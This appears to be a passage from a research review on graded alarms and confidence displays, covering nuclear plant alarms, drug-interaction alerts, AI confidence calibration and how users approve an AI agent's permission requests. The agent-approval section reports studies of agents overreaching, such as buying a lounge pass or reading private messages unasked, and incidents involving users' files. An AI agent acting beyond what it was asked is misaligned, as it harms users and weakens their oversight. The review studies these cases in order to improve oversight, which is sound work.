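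Ten of the 12 operators preferred hiding alarms to demoting them to a separate list, because that list rarely contained anything useful and someone might read the wrong list. The operators did not want the system to delete alarms completely, though. All 12 ranked the version that removed no alarms last, although their crews performed as well with it as with the others. Their preferences were therefore a poor guide to performance, at least over a few days of testing.

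### What six crews can show

Brookhaven considered and rejected three flaws that could have hidden real differences: features that cancelled each other out, unsuitable scenarios and poor measures. It concluded that the differences between the alarm systems really were small, because all were well designed and skilled operators could get the same information elsewhere. Operators confirmed that they changed their methods. They gave up on the message list when alarms became numerous, and one said he stopped using the alarm system as soon as he recognised the disturbance.

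The small sample is another possible explanation. The published spread of scores gives a rough estimate of the smallest true difference that the experiment had an 80 percent chance of detecting:

detectable difference ≈ 2.94 × s × √(2/k) / √n

Here s is the standard deviation of scores between trials, k is the number of trials each crew did with each method, n is the number of crews, and 2.94 reflects the significance level and the small sample. For task scores with demoted and hidden alarms, s is about 17.6, k is 4 and n is 6, so the detectable difference is about 15 points. The observed difference was 5 points in favour of hiding. If that difference is real, detecting it reliably would take about 35 crews, or 70 professional operators.

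For plant deviation, the same calculation gives 0.8, while the average deviation was only 0.9. An alarm system could have nearly doubled the deviation, and the test would still have had a one-in-five chance of missing the difference. The calculation treats trials as independent. If some crews were consistently better than others, comparing each crew with itself would make the test somewhat more sensitive.

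The experiment also cannot show whether ranking alarms helps operators, because all eight systems coloured alarms by priority, with red for first priority, yellow for second and magenta for threats to critical safety functions. Brookhaven suggests that removing alarms might have helped more if the colours had not already made the important ones easy to find. If so, colour ranking substantially helps operators find important alarms in a flood, but testing this requires a group whose alarms all look the same.

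### Three-state alarms for two linked faults

*Fault Diagnosis with Multi-State Alarms in a Nuclear Power Control Simulator* (Ragsdale, Lew and colleagues, 2012) compared alarm types directly, but with 60 students and a much simpler simulator. The alarms showed how likely a fault was, not how severe. Students controlled the level, flow and temperature of water in a simulated system while a second screen showed alarms for two nuclear plant faults, a broken steam line and a ruptured steam generator tube. They could ignore an alarm or click on it to see the fault's indicators. If both faults occurred together, the indicators for the ruptured tube could be misleading.

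Each fault was present in half of the 40 cycles. The two-state alarm never missed a fault, but half of its alarms were false. The three-state system divided its alerts into alarms, 90 percent of which were true, and warnings, 10 percent of which were true.

Ragsdale and colleagues measured sensitivity, or how well students investigated true alerts and ignored false ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For the steam line, students with three-state alarms scored 0.92, compared with 0.47 for those with two-state alarms. Students also trusted the three-state alarms more, as did the undergraduates in a related experiment, *A study on trust in alarms in a nuclear power plant*.

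However, the comparison was unfair to the two-state alarm. If a fault is present in half of all cycles, an alarm that never misses one and is right half the time must sound in every cycle. The two-state alarm therefore gave students no information about whether a fault was present, so a score near chance was inevitable. A two-state alarm with the stricter threshold would have been right 90 percent of the time and missed only one fault in ten. As in the student plant experiments, the gain could have come from the better threshold rather than the extra level.

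Grading helped less with diagnosis. Scores for the steam line were only slightly higher with three states (0.97) than with two (0.92), probably because students with the two-state alarm checked the indicators after most alarms, and the indicators were correct. For the ruptured tube, whose indicators could be misleading, the scores were 0.76 and 0.66. The alert level evidently gave students additional evidence when the instruments were unreliable. The advantage of three states was clearest when both faults were present.

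Graded alarms may lead people to skip useful checks. Students tended not to respond to warnings, which was reasonable for each warning on its own. But checking the steam line's indicators would also have helped them judge whether to believe the tube's alarm. Ragsdale and colleagues report that students with a three-state alarm for the steam line and a two-state alarm for the tube tended to skip this check, which made the tube's alarm harder to judge. However, their results also show performance dropping to chance in a group with the opposite arrangement, so the explanation remains uncertain. The risk is plausible in a real plant, where one fault often changes the meaning of another's alarms.

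### Ranking drug interactions

Hospital ordering systems compare each new prescription with the patient's other drugs and alert the doctor to possible interactions. The doctor can accept the alert by changing the order, or override it. To rank these alerts, someone has to decide how severe each interaction is.

*Criteria for assessing high-priority drug-drug interactions for clinical decision support* reports that experts agreed severity should depend mainly on the risk of giving two drugs together compared with the benefit. That balance differs between patients, but the companies that supply interaction databases don't know who will receive the drugs, so they rate each pair for a generic situation. One expert added that an interaction should count as more severe if the doctor has an easy alternative, because there is less reason to accept the risk. The literature shows no consensus on how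 many severity levels to use. The US Veterans Administration uses two, "critical" and "significant", while others have suggested five.

*Tiering Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts by Severity Increases Compliance Rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) compared past inpatient alerts at two hospitals, only one of which ranked alerts by severity. Clinicians accepted 100 percent of the most severe alerts at the hospital that ranked them and 34 percent at the other, according to *Pharmacists’ Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review (DUR)*.

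A rate of exactly 100 percent is a doubtful measure of human judgement. A system that blocks an order until the doctor changes it would produce the same figure, whatever the doctor thought of the alert. If the top tier worked this way, the result would reflect the effect of blocking the order more than the effect of showing the alert's severity.

The two hospitals could also have differed in other ways that affect acceptance, such as their patients, the experience of their doctors, the wording of the alerts or the number of other alerts on the screen. A large number of alerts does not solve this problem, because the study still has only one hospital in each condition. With 10,000 alerts at each hospital, chance alone would rarely shift an acceptance rate by more than about one percentage point, so even a small difference between the doctors would look statistically convincing.

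Other evidence suggests that a severity label alone has little effect. Patient Safety Solutions' *Patient Safety Tip of the Week* (2009) contrasts Paterno and colleagues' result with a study of electronic prescribing in which clinicians were only slightly more likely to accept high-severity alerts than moderate or low ones. They were especially likely to override an alert if the patient had taken the drug before. A doctor may know that a patient has tolerated a combination, which the severity rating doesn't take into account.

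### Accepting an alert is not always right

Many drug interaction alerts require no change. *Drug interaction alerts in older primary care patients* classified only one alert in 11 as justifying action before the patient's next regular visit. In the other cases, someone was already dealing with the risk, for example by monitoring blood tests, or the alert was not relevant. The study also cites research that found overrides appropriate in up to 84 percent of cases.

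In an invented example, two doctors each receive 110 alerts, ten of which require a change. The first accepts 11, including all ten that matter, and so makes one needless change. The second accepts 55, including only five that matter, and so misses five dangerous combinations and makes 50 needless changes. The second doctor's acceptance rate is nevertheless five times as high (50 percent against 10).

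A higher acceptance rate therefore improves care only if most of the additional accepted alerts required a change. Testing this requires either a separate judgement of each case, preferably by clinicians who do not know which display the doctor saw, or data on whether patients came to harm. The difference between 34 and 100 percent shows that clinicians at the two hospitals behaved differently, but not how many of the extra changes benefited the patient.

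### A top tier that doctors override

A hospital can rank alerts by severity and still put too many in the top tier. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* examined 38,409 "very severe" alerts at a large teaching hospital between 2019 and 2021. Doctors overrode 88.2 percent of them.

Pharmacists reviewed some of the overrides and recommended a change in only 3.2 percent of those. Doctors accepted about four-fifths of these recommendations. If the pharmacists were right and the reviewed overrides were typical, blocking every overridden order would have prevented one mistake for every 30 needless blocks. Under the decision rule for alerts that nobody can check, blocking would be worthwhile only if a missed interaction were more than about 30 times as bad as a needless block. That may be true of an interaction that causes a fatal bleed, but it is unlikely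 to be true of every interaction in the tier. The pharmacists could have missed some errors, which would strengthen the case for blocking.

The alerts may have done harm despite the low rate of recommended changes. So many unneeded alerts could cause a cry-wolf effect, in which doctors click past one that matters. A count of overrides cannot show how often this happens, because the records do not distinguish careful overrides from careless ones.

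A single combination of two kinds of blood thinner, a newer oral drug and a low-molecular-weight heparin (usually injected), accounted for 49.8 percent of the alerts. Many false alerts arose because the system checked for interactions over too long a period, so it could flag two drugs that the patient was not taking together. Others arose because it did not use information about the patient, such as the QTc interval, a heart measurement that helps show whether certain drug combinations are dangerous.

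Correcting the rule for the blood thinners could therefore remove up to half of the top-tier alerts without changing any others. *Screening for Potential Drug–Drug Interactions in Patients Receiving Anticoagulant Therapy* recommends interrupting doctors for severe interactions, presenting milder ones less intrusively, and adjusting alerts for the patient's age and any kidney or liver problems. The same two drugs might then trigger an interruption for a patient with failing kidneys and a less intrusive notice for someone else. Adding more severity levels without this patient information would sort the false alerts into more categories without reducing their number.

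## Confidence levels from AI detectors and assistants

Hospital systems usually take the severity of a drug interaction from a list compiled in advance. An AI detector calculates a score for each new case, and the display turns it into a percentage or a label such as "warning". In the simulated plant, the experimenters chose how often each level would be right, but designers of an AI system have to measure this and can get it badly wrong.

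### From a score to a displayed level

*Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) describes how models produce confidence scores. Some models, such as logistic regression, produce a probability directly. A random forest's score can be the share of its decision trees that vote for an answer. A neural network usually applies a function called softmax, which turns its outputs into positive numbers that add up to 1. The display can show the score itself or use thresholds to convert it to a level, such as "high" above 0.9 and "medium" above 0.7.

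None of these methods guarantees that the number matches how often the model is right. A model is calibrated if, of the cases it shows as 80 percent confident, about 80 percent are correct. To test this, designers need cases with known answers that the model has not seen in training. They group the cases by displayed confidence and count how many in each group are correct. Here is what they might find for an overconfident model, with invented numbers:

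| Confidence shown | Results | Errors the display implies | Actual errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 400 | 20 | 80 |
| 80% | 300 | 60 | 105 |
| 60% | 300 | 120 | 135 |

Suppose that missing an error is ten times as bad as having to make a check, and that checks always find errors. A check is then worthwhile if the chance of an error is above 10 percent. A user who relied on the display would skip checking the top 400 results, expecting them to contain 20 errors. In fact 80 errors would get through, which is as bad as having to make 800 checks, when 400 checks would have caught them all.

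The model still ranks the results correctly, so the designers could fix the display by relabelling 95 percent as 80 percent. Relabelling can't help if the score fails to separate right answers from wrong ones. Underconfidence also does harm. In the experiments in *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024), people relied too little on an underconfident AI, so their accuracy improved less.

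A display calibrated in the laboratory can be badly miscalibrated in use if critical events are rarer than they were in testing. Du, Huang and Yang (2019), in *Not all information is equal*, give the example of an airport detector that recognises 95 percent of threats and clears 95 percent of harmless bags. Its alarms would be correct 95 percent of the time in a test set where half the bags contain a threat, but only 16 percent of the time at an airport where 1 percent do.

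A system's reliability can also change while it is in use. Marusich, Files and colleagues point out in *Trust Calibration for Joint Human/AI Decision-making in Dynamic and Uncertain Contexts* that people's trust tends to lag behind such changes. Displaying a confidence score could shorten the lag, provided the score falls when accuracy does.

### Four-level advice on X-ray images

Zhou (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, compared binary and four-level advice at a simulated subway checkpoint and found that the four-level advice did harm when the aid was most reliable. Graduate students had nine seconds to decide whether an X-ray image of a bag showed a forbidden item, such as a knife, and 30 percent of the images showed one. The aid was right 70, 80 or 90 percent of the time for different groups of six students, who knew its accuracy. Every student judged 100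 images with each type of advice.

The table shows how many of 100 images received each message, with the share that contained a forbidden item in brackets.

| Message | 70% aid | 80% aid | 90% aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary "Danger" | 42 (50%) | 38 (63%) | 34 (79%) |
| Binary "Safe" | 58 (16%) | 62 (10%) | 66 (5%) |
| Graded "Danger" | 13 (69%) | 22 (77%) | 27 (89%) |
| Graded "Warning" | 29 (41%) | 16 (44%) | 7 (43%) |
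| Graded "Possible safe" | 35 (20%) | 20 (20%) | 9 (22%) |
| Graded "Safe" | 23 (9%) | 42 (5%) | 57 (2%) |

The counts show that "Danger" and "Safe" were both more reliable in the graded format, although Zhou writes that they conveyed the same information in both formats.

With binary advice, joint sensitivity rose with the aid's reliability, from a d′ of about 1.8 to 2.4 and then 2.8. With graded advice, it peaked at 80 percent reliability and fell to 1.87 at 90 percent, well below the 2.56 that the aid achieved alone. The two formats did not differ significantly at 70 or 80 percent.

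Zhou suggests that finer levels add little when an aid is nearly always right, and that the extra messages cause stress and confusion. But the 90 percent aid gave an intermediate message for only 16 images in 100. If students were equally accurate on dangerous and harmless bags, a d′ of 2.8 means about eight errors per 100 images, and 1.87 means about 17. The nine extra errors with the graded format are unlikely to have all come from those 16 images, because students would have had to get most of them wrong. If the effect is real, the graded format must also have made students less willing to follow the clear messages. Zhou estimates that most of them would have had a d′ of roughly 2 without any aid, so students using the graded format did about as well as if they had ignored the aid.

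The difference at 90 percent reliability was statistically strong (p = 0.003), but it comes from only six students. A single poor performer could not have produced it, because if the other five had kept their binary average, the sixth would have needed a d′ of about −3, getting nearly every image wrong. But two students answering at random would have been enough to produce it.

Zhou also excluded one student for scoring below the aid, taking this as a sign that he had misunderstood or ignored the instructions. But the remaining students also scored below the aid on average with graded advice at 90 percent. Excluding people for this could bias the comparison in either direction, depending on which group the student was in. Zhou recruited 21 students and analysed 18, but did not explain why the other two were missing.

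Zhou recommends graded advice for less reliable aids, but the evidence for this is even weaker. Students with the 70 percent aid said in interviews that they wanted more information, and they rated the graded format highest on several measures of trust. Neither the differences in trust ratings nor the difference in accuracy was significant.

### Which figure to show

Du and colleagues tested which description of an aid's reliability helps people most. Their 60 participants used a joystick to keep a drifting circle centred while looking for a person in photos from simulated drones. They could see only one task at a time, and switching took half a second. A detector announced "Danger" when it recognised a person. Each participant did 50 ten-second trials with a weaker detector (d′ = 1.5) and 50 with a better one (d′ = 3).

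Everyone received a binary alert, but three groups saw different figures on the screen. For the weaker detector, the first group saw that it was right 74 percent of the time overall. The second saw its predictive values, which were 54 percent when it gave an alert and 92 percent when it stayed silent. The third saw its hit rate of 87 percent and its correct-rejection rate (the share of safe trials in which it stayed silent) of 69 percent. The table gives results for the weaker detector first, then for the better one.

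| Figures shown | Alerts reported without checking | Silent trials left unchecked | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall reliability | 32%, 58% | 47%, 80% | 10.58, 12.15 |
| Predictive values | 18%, 48% | 84%, 91% | 10.97, 12.22 |
| Hit and correct-rejection rates | 33%, 55% | 38%, 60% | 9.93, 11.38 |

People who saw hit and correct-rejection rates scored significantly lower than those who saw predictive values or an overall figure. They found as many threats, but spent so much time checking silent trials that they did worse at tracking. People who saw predictive values left more silent trials unchecked than either other group, but their total scores were not reliably higher than those of people who saw the overall figure. Trust ratings did not differ between the groups.

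Predictive values are easier to act on because someone who hears "Danger" wants to know how likely a threat is, which the hit rate alone does not show. Getting from the hit rate to the PPV takes Bayes' theorem:

PPV = (hit rate × base rate) / (hit rate × base rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − base rate))

The false-alarm rate is 1 minus the correct-rejection rate. People find this calculation hard even when they have all the numbers, and Du and colleagues did not tell participants the base rate.

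Du and colleagues treat the predictive values as ideal rates of behaviour, so that people should accept 54 percent of the weaker detector's alerts without checking. This is probability matching, but the scoring favours a different policy. A detected threat earned five points, minus half a point for each second taken, and correctly reporting no threat earned five. If a report takes one second without checking and three with it, checking gains about 1.75 points after an alert from the weaker detector, mostly by avoiding false reports, but only 0.27 points after silence. If people lost about one tracking point per check, they should have checked after every alert and never after silence. The group given predictive values came closest to this.

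Each level of a graded display has a different predictive value, so designers could print that value beside the level's label. Zhou's students would have learned more from "Warning: 4 in 10 are real" than they did from "Warning".

### Following right and wrong advice

People may follow an AI more often when it shows its confidence, which helps only if the extra advice they follow is right. Behzad and colleagues measured how often people followed the advice separately from how often they were right to follow it. They asked 272 people to judge from census data whether each of 40 Californians earned more than $80,000. Four groups received advice from an AI that was right in 32 of the 40 cases. One group saw only the advice, and a second also learned that the AI was 80 percent accurate. A third saw the AI's confidence in each case, and a fourth saw how accurate it had been for similar people.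 The researchers chose the cases so that half of the AI's errors came with suitably low confidence and half with misleadingly high confidence.

The table shows how often people's final answers matched the AI's. The rates are estimates from the published regression results, for a 37-year-old (the average age) who got three-quarters of the practice cases right.

| Display | Right advice | Wrong advice, high confidence | Wrong advice, low confidence |
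|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 92% | 84% | 63% |
| With confidence | 96% | 94% | 51% |
| With accuracy for similar people | 96% | 91% | 49% |

Showing the AI's confidence made people reject more of the errors the score flagged and accept more of the errors it didn't. The two effects nearly cancelled out, so people followed wrong advice about as often as before. Most of the improvement came from following correct advice more often, which added about 1.2 correct answers out of 40.

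Average scores were 79.0 percent when people saw only the AI's advice and 82.5 percent when they also saw its confidence, compared with 80 percent for the AI alone. Behzad and colleagues report a significant gain over people who had no AI, but they recruited that group separately, so the comparison was not randomised. They also suggest that showing accuracy for similar people produced slightly better-calibrated trust than showing confidence, though the difference was not significant.

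If all eight errors had been overconfident, the confidence display would have led to about 0.75 more wrong acceptances along with the 1.2 additional right ones. It would then do more harm than good if following wrong advice were more than 1.6 times as harmful as rejecting right advice. The calibration of the top confidence level therefore matters most where errors are serious.

High AI confidence can also make users more confident in their own decisions. In an experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people rated this confidence about 0.25 points higher on a seven-point scale when the AI's certainty was high. The correctness of the AI's advice made a difference of only 0.14 points, and explanations made no difference.

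The content of AI advice can influence users more than its stated confidence. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) tested an AI lie detector with five confidence levels, from "indecisive" to "very confident". As the title indicates, people wrongly rejected confident judgments that someone was lying. Users may be reluctant to call a stranger a liar based on a high confidence level alone.

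An AI can also withhold advice when its confidence is low, much like Swanson's aids that gave no verdict on intermediate readings. In principle, the advice it does give deserves more trust. But *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) reports that withholding some advice made users with low perceived expertise less likely to accept the rest, even though the instructions had described it as high-confidence.

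In *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences*, Malamas and Koutras (2026) had people assess simulated computer-security alerts with an AI that recommended a priority and severity for each. People were more likely to accept recommendations in assertive language than hedged ones, and a run of high-confidence recommendations moved them towards accepting automatically. People who received misleading advice early on kept overriding the AI even after it improved.

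This evidence is weak. Malamas and Koutras describe the patterns without giving significance tests or acceptance rates for right and wrong advice. They also say that all participants saw the same alerts in the same order, so it is unclear how only some could have received misleading advice early.

Trust ratings cannot fill this gap. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* (Fike, Wang and Bashir, 2026) reviewed six studies and found none that formally tested whether people's reliance on a system tracked its accuracy. In one study, people's trust ratings fell after the AI made errors, but their reliance on it fell less.

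### Approving an AI agent's actions

Many AI agents request permission before taking actions such as running commands, deleting files or sending email. If an agent requests permission for every action, the requests work like an alarm that sounds whether or not there is danger. Nearly all the actions are harmless, so one would expect a strong cry-wolf effect.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest published figures, which cover the company's coding agent. Users approve 97 percent of its permission requests. This alone does not show carelessness, since most requests are probably safe. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, replacing one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or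 more requests.

Anthropic's automated reviewer, called auto mode, blocked 89 percent of the same commands. Anthropic was promoting its own product and did not report in its announcement how many safe commands the reviewer blocked in this test. The testers also worked in an environment built for the study, so they risked less than people working on their own files.

Users read some requests critically. They reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, although they may do so for reasons unrelated to safety. Developers also review some things more carefully than others. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) found that 61 percent of surveyed developers who carefully reviewed most or all AI-written code still often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents were more likely to approve actions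 without close review, even after the researchers adjusted for how much they used agents.

Many requests also give users too little information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 incident reports and linked 31 to requests that showed a command without its effect on the user's files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but the script can contain anything. The user had turned on automatic approval in 80 of the 290 reports, including at least six of those 31.

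Better information can help people tell safe requests from unsafe ones. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), people approved 55.0 percent of unsafe requests with a conventional prompt and 24.2 percent with the most detailed one. They also approved slightly fewer legitimate requests (85.8 percent, down from 91.7), so part of the change was general caution. But they also got better at telling the two kinds of request apart, with d′ rising from about 1.3 to 1.8 when refusals of unsafe requests are counted as hits. Most of the improvement came from adding facts. Presenting the same facts in a new format instead of a chronological log had no clear effect.

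Sorting actions by risk before anyone sees them reduces the number of requests. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reported in May that no product on the market used risk-adaptive screening. Auto mode, which became the default on most of Anthropic's individual and team plans in August, comes close to this. It lets safe actions proceed and blocks risky ones, and the agent then looks for another way or asks the user.

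*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) comes closest to a controlled comparison of sorted and uniform requests. Its 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven actions went beyond what the user had asked for, for example by buying a lounge pass or reading private messages. One group approved or denied every action. In a second group, a model allowed eight actions and referred the other ten, including all seven that overreached, to the participant.

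Sorting raised the share of displayed requests that deserved refusal from 39 to 70 percent, but people did not block more of the overreaching actions. They blocked 53.9 percent, compared with 59.6 percent in the group that saw every request. Yan's comparisons with a third group have margins of error of about 12 points, so this six-point gap could easily be chance. Sorting cut the average time spent on decisions from 142 to 120 seconds.

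The third group set its own levels, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which postponed most decisions, and then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about. Overall, they blocked only about 40 percent of all overreaching actions. Yan recruited some of this group later than the others, so differences between the people may explain part of the gap. Some of the overreach was also mild, such as phoning the airport to confirm a flight, which nearly everyone in all three groups allowed.

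The requests in Yan's study described each action in the same words for every group and showed no risk level. There appears to be no published experiment that shows people the same agent actions with and without one. Anthropic's figures suggest that having fewer requests would not be enough by itself. Even if people stayed as alert as they are early in a session, they would still approve about five in six dangerous commands. A risk level would have to make them read the request differently. It might convey whether an action can be undone and whether it matches what the user wanted, since the software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cared about both.

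Yan built a classifier that assigns an agent's tools to categories such as "delete" or "spend", but its confidence was a poor guide to which decisions the user should check. When a simulated rule banned a category, the classifier let through 14 percent of the tools that belonged in it. Referring low-confidence decisions to the user reduced this to 11 percent, but raised needless interruptions from 4 to 7 percent. The classifier made most of its dangerous mistakes with high confidence, so a display based on that score would not have prompted the user to check them.

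## Experiments that would show which effects dominate

Grading can change what operators do in several ways at once, and most experiments have compared too few displays to separate them. Four accounts each fit part of the evidence:

- Grading informs operators, so they give each alert the weight it deserves.
- Grading licenses neglect, because a low level or a silent display seems to excuse operators from looking.
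- Grading helps only by reserving the alarm for strong evidence, which a binary alarm with a higher threshold would do just as well.
- Extra levels slow operators down, because they have to read the level or choose to wait for a higher one.

More than one of these can be true of the same display. Wickens and Colcombe found no general benefit from a third alert level. The third level may have had very little effect, or the benefit of the extra information may have been cancelled out because it slowed the pilots down.

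### Adding up the harm

To find out which effects dominate, researchers can compare the expected loss with and without grading:

loss = C_miss × M + C_wrong × W + C_delay × D + C_false × F

M is the number of critical events that operators fail to handle, W is the number they handle with the wrong action, D is the total delay in handling the rest, and F is the number of needless interventions. Each C is the harm per unit of the corresponding quantity. The benefits of grading outweigh its drawbacks if grading lowers the total harm.

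In a hypothetical example, operators with a graded display leave more warnings unanswered than operators with a binary alarm, but make fewer unnecessary interventions.

| Outcome | Binary | Graded | Harm per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed events | 4 | 7 | 5 or 20 |
| Wrong actions | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Minutes of delay | 20 | 30 | 0.2 |
| Needless interventions | 60 | 30 | 1 |
| Total harm if a miss counts as 5 | 104 | 83 | |
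| Total harm if a miss counts as 20 | 164 | 188 | |

Grading helps in one calculation and harms in the other, although operators behave identically in both. Its benefits and harms are equal when a miss is 12 times as bad as a needless intervention. Researchers should therefore decide how to weight these two errors before they collect data, and publish the break-even ratio for readers who would weight them differently.

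Delay needs careful scoring because the harm it causes rarely grows in proportion to its length. A two-second delay may do no harm when a tank has ten minutes left to fill, but a great deal when two aircraft are five seconds apart. An action that comes too late to prevent the harm should count as a miss.

### The same evidence on four displays

An experiment can separate the four accounts if one detector drives every display. Suppose each participant monitors a simulated plant while doing a second task, and judges 1,000 cases, of which 50 are critical. The detector has a d′ of 2.5, and the displays present its evidence in different ways:

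| Evidence | Cases | Critical | Liberal binary | Conservative binary | Three stages | Continuous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 105 | 42 (40%) | Alarm | Alarm | Alarm | Above 9% |
| Middling | 145 | 6 (4%) | Alarm | No alert | Warning | 2% to 9% |
| Weak | 750 | 2 (0.3%) | No alert | No alert | No alert | Below 2% |

Merging the three-stage display's warnings with its alarms produces the liberal display, and deleting the warnings produces the conservative one. Zirk and colleagues did not match their displays this way. Their conservative alarm sounded about twice as often as the top level of their three-stage display, so the two displays differed in alarm threshold as well as in number of levels.

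The second factor is the penalty for a cross-check. Participants would lose 10 units for a miss, 1 for a needless intervention, and either 0.1 or 1 for a check, which always reveals the truth. Schuler (2024), in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, adds checking to the choice between acting on an alert and ignoring it. Operators should choose the option with the lowest expected loss. Acting unchecked on an alarm with a PPV of 40 percent loses 0.6 units on average, and ignoring a warning with a PPV of 4 percent loses 0.4, so a check is worthwhile only if its penalty is below those amounts. Participants should therefore check both alerts when the penalty is 0.1 and neither when it is 1.

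The next table shows the lowest loss that a participant could achieve per 1,000 cases.

| Display | Costly checks | Cheap checks |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal binary | 222 | 45 |
| Conservative binary | 143 | 91 |
| Three stages | 143 | 45 |

The continuous display allows about the same results as the three-stage display. Each binary alarm suits only one of the two penalties for checking, while the three-stage display lets participants match the better binary alarm under both. If they do, the grading is giving them useful information. If they treat warnings like silence, they will do only as well as people with the conservative alarm, and when the penalty for checking is low, they will lose about 91 units instead of 45.

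An experiment cannot separate these two accounts if operators cannot check alerts, or if checking takes a lot of time or effort, because they can then do equally well with the three-stage display or the conservative alarm. The evidence that a conservative alarm works as well as grading comes from such experiments.

The six critical cases with middling evidence help show whether people neglect warnings. People with the conservative alarm get no signal for these cases and find only those they happen to check. If people with the three-stage display miss more of these cases, the word "warning" must be reassuring them. If they miss fewer, the warning helps, even if they respond to it less often than they should.

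Researchers can test whether extra alert levels slow people down by using the cases with strong evidence, which produce the same alarm on three of the displays. If people take longer to respond to that alarm when the display also gives warnings, the extra level is responsible.

| Dominant effect | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Informing operators | Three stages match the liberal alarm when checks are cheap and the conservative alarm when they are costly |
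| Licensing neglect | People with three stages check less than they should, and miss more low-level and silent events than people with either binary alarm |
| Raising the threshold | Three stages produce the same results as the conservative alarm whatever checks cost |
| Slowing the response | People take longer to act on the same strong evidence when there are more levels |

### Labels that exaggerate

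The third factor is whether the displayed levels are calibrated. In the calibrated version, each display could print how often its alerts are right, such as "40%" beside an alarm and "4%" beside a warning. An overconfident version would print "95%" and "0.5%" for the same alerts, and the binary alarms would also show exaggerated figures.

When checking adds little to the loss, a person who believed the exaggerated figures would act on every alarm without checking and ignore every warning, raising the loss from 45 units to 143. A person who responded only to the colour of the light would do equally well with either version. The comparison therefore shows both how much harm bad calibration does and whether people use the numbers.

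Feedback during the experiment could hide the difference between displays. Schuler found that students who weren't told how reliable an aid was performed much like those who were, because they learned after every trial whether the aid had been right. Operators in real plants often never find out whether a warning they ignored was true. Researchers should therefore withhold feedback during the main session and let participants discover errors only through their own checks. This would also reproduce a problem with overconfident displays, that people who believe them have the fewest chances to discover they are wrong.

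Four displays, two levels of checking effort and two kinds of label make 16 combinations. Each participant should use only one, because someone who has learned to ignore warnings on one display may carry the habit to the next.

### How much checking is enough

Aerossurance's *Complacency* quotes Moray and Inagaki's objection from 2000 that calling an operator complacent blames the operator for failing to detect a signal, when a poorly designed system may be at fault. Experimenters can meet this objection by calculating the best rate of checking and counting operators as complacent only if they check less often than that.

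By that standard, participants who never check the silent cases in the proposed experiment are behaving correctly. Only 2 of the 750 are critical, so a check saves less than 0.03 units on average and uses at least 0.1. To test whether participants neglect silent cases, researchers have to add an event that is clearly worth checking for.

The experiments could include one serious failure near the end of the session, in which a sensor sticks and the display shows nothing wrong, as in the silent failures of automated cars. A separate gauge, which participants do not see during ordinary checks, would drift visibly for 20 cases before the damage occurs. The damage would cost 500 units, and participants would know that such a failure is possible. Looking at the gauge once every 20 cases would always catch the drift. This would cost 5 units per session if each look costs 0.1 units, or 50 if each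 look costs 1 unit. Looking less often would save little and risk losing 500 units.

The best interval between looks depends mainly on how long the drift lasts. When each look takes little time, the best interval stays at 20 cases as long as the chance of a failure in the session is above 1 percent. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* reports a similar result for a flight simulation, where the automation's reliability did not change the best way to divide attention. Participants with constant, highly reliable automation monitored it less efficiently than the model recommended, but they improved over time. The paper argues that this improvement does not fit complacency, which one would expect to grow as people come to trust a system. Participants could also have improved because practice at the other tasks left them more time for monitoring.

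Schuler directly compared how often people checked alarms with a calculated optimum. 125 students each did 100 trials of the tracking and drone-photo task that Du and colleagues had used. Between 10 and 50 percent of trials contained a person, depending on the group, so the alarm was right between 18 and 67 percent of the time. A correct answer earned up to five points. Schuler estimated that each check lowered the tracking score by 3.97 points and could save at most 2.5, so students should never have checked. In the last quarter of the session they still checked between 40 and 65 percent of alarms, which on these figures is the opposite of complacency.

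The estimate that a check lowers the tracking score by 3.97 points is doubtful, though. Schuler compared scores from trials with and without a check, but the students chose when to check. They checked more often early in the session, when they were also worse at tracking, so part of the difference probably reflects inexperience. Students whose alarm was right 46 percent of the time checked the most, and they would have been right to do so if a check lowered the score by less than 2.3 points. Researchers can avoid the problem by deducting a fixed number of points for each check.

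Schuler also pooled 22 articles on binary aids. For every 10 percentage points by which an alarm's PPV rose, the share of alarms people followed without checking rose by about 7 points, and the share they checked fell by about 5. Schuler suggests that people check appropriately, but the direction of the change can't show this unless the costs are known, and the checking figures come from only three articles. If people also respond to reliability within a graded display, they should check its less reliable levels more, unless those levels are so unreliable that ignoring them is better.

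### Measuring what operators know and do

Questions that test awareness should be about the plant, because questions about the colour of the last alert would favour displays with memorable colours. Pausing the simulation to ask questions may remind participants to look around, so half of them should work without pauses.

Li and colleagues used eye tracking to separate warnings that people did not see from ones they saw but did not record. Eye tracking can also show whether people looked at the underlying data before they dismissed a warning.

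Researchers should also ask participants how many warnings in 100 they believe are true. Aerossurance describes a proposal by safety consultant Gemma Innes-Jones to replace the term "complacency" with two ideas, failing to perceive a risk and tolerating a perceived risk. If one warning in 25 is true, a participant who thinks the rate is one in 200 has misjudged the risk, and better labels might help. But someone who knows the rate and still ignores every warning has decided to accept the risk, and may need an easier way to check warnings.

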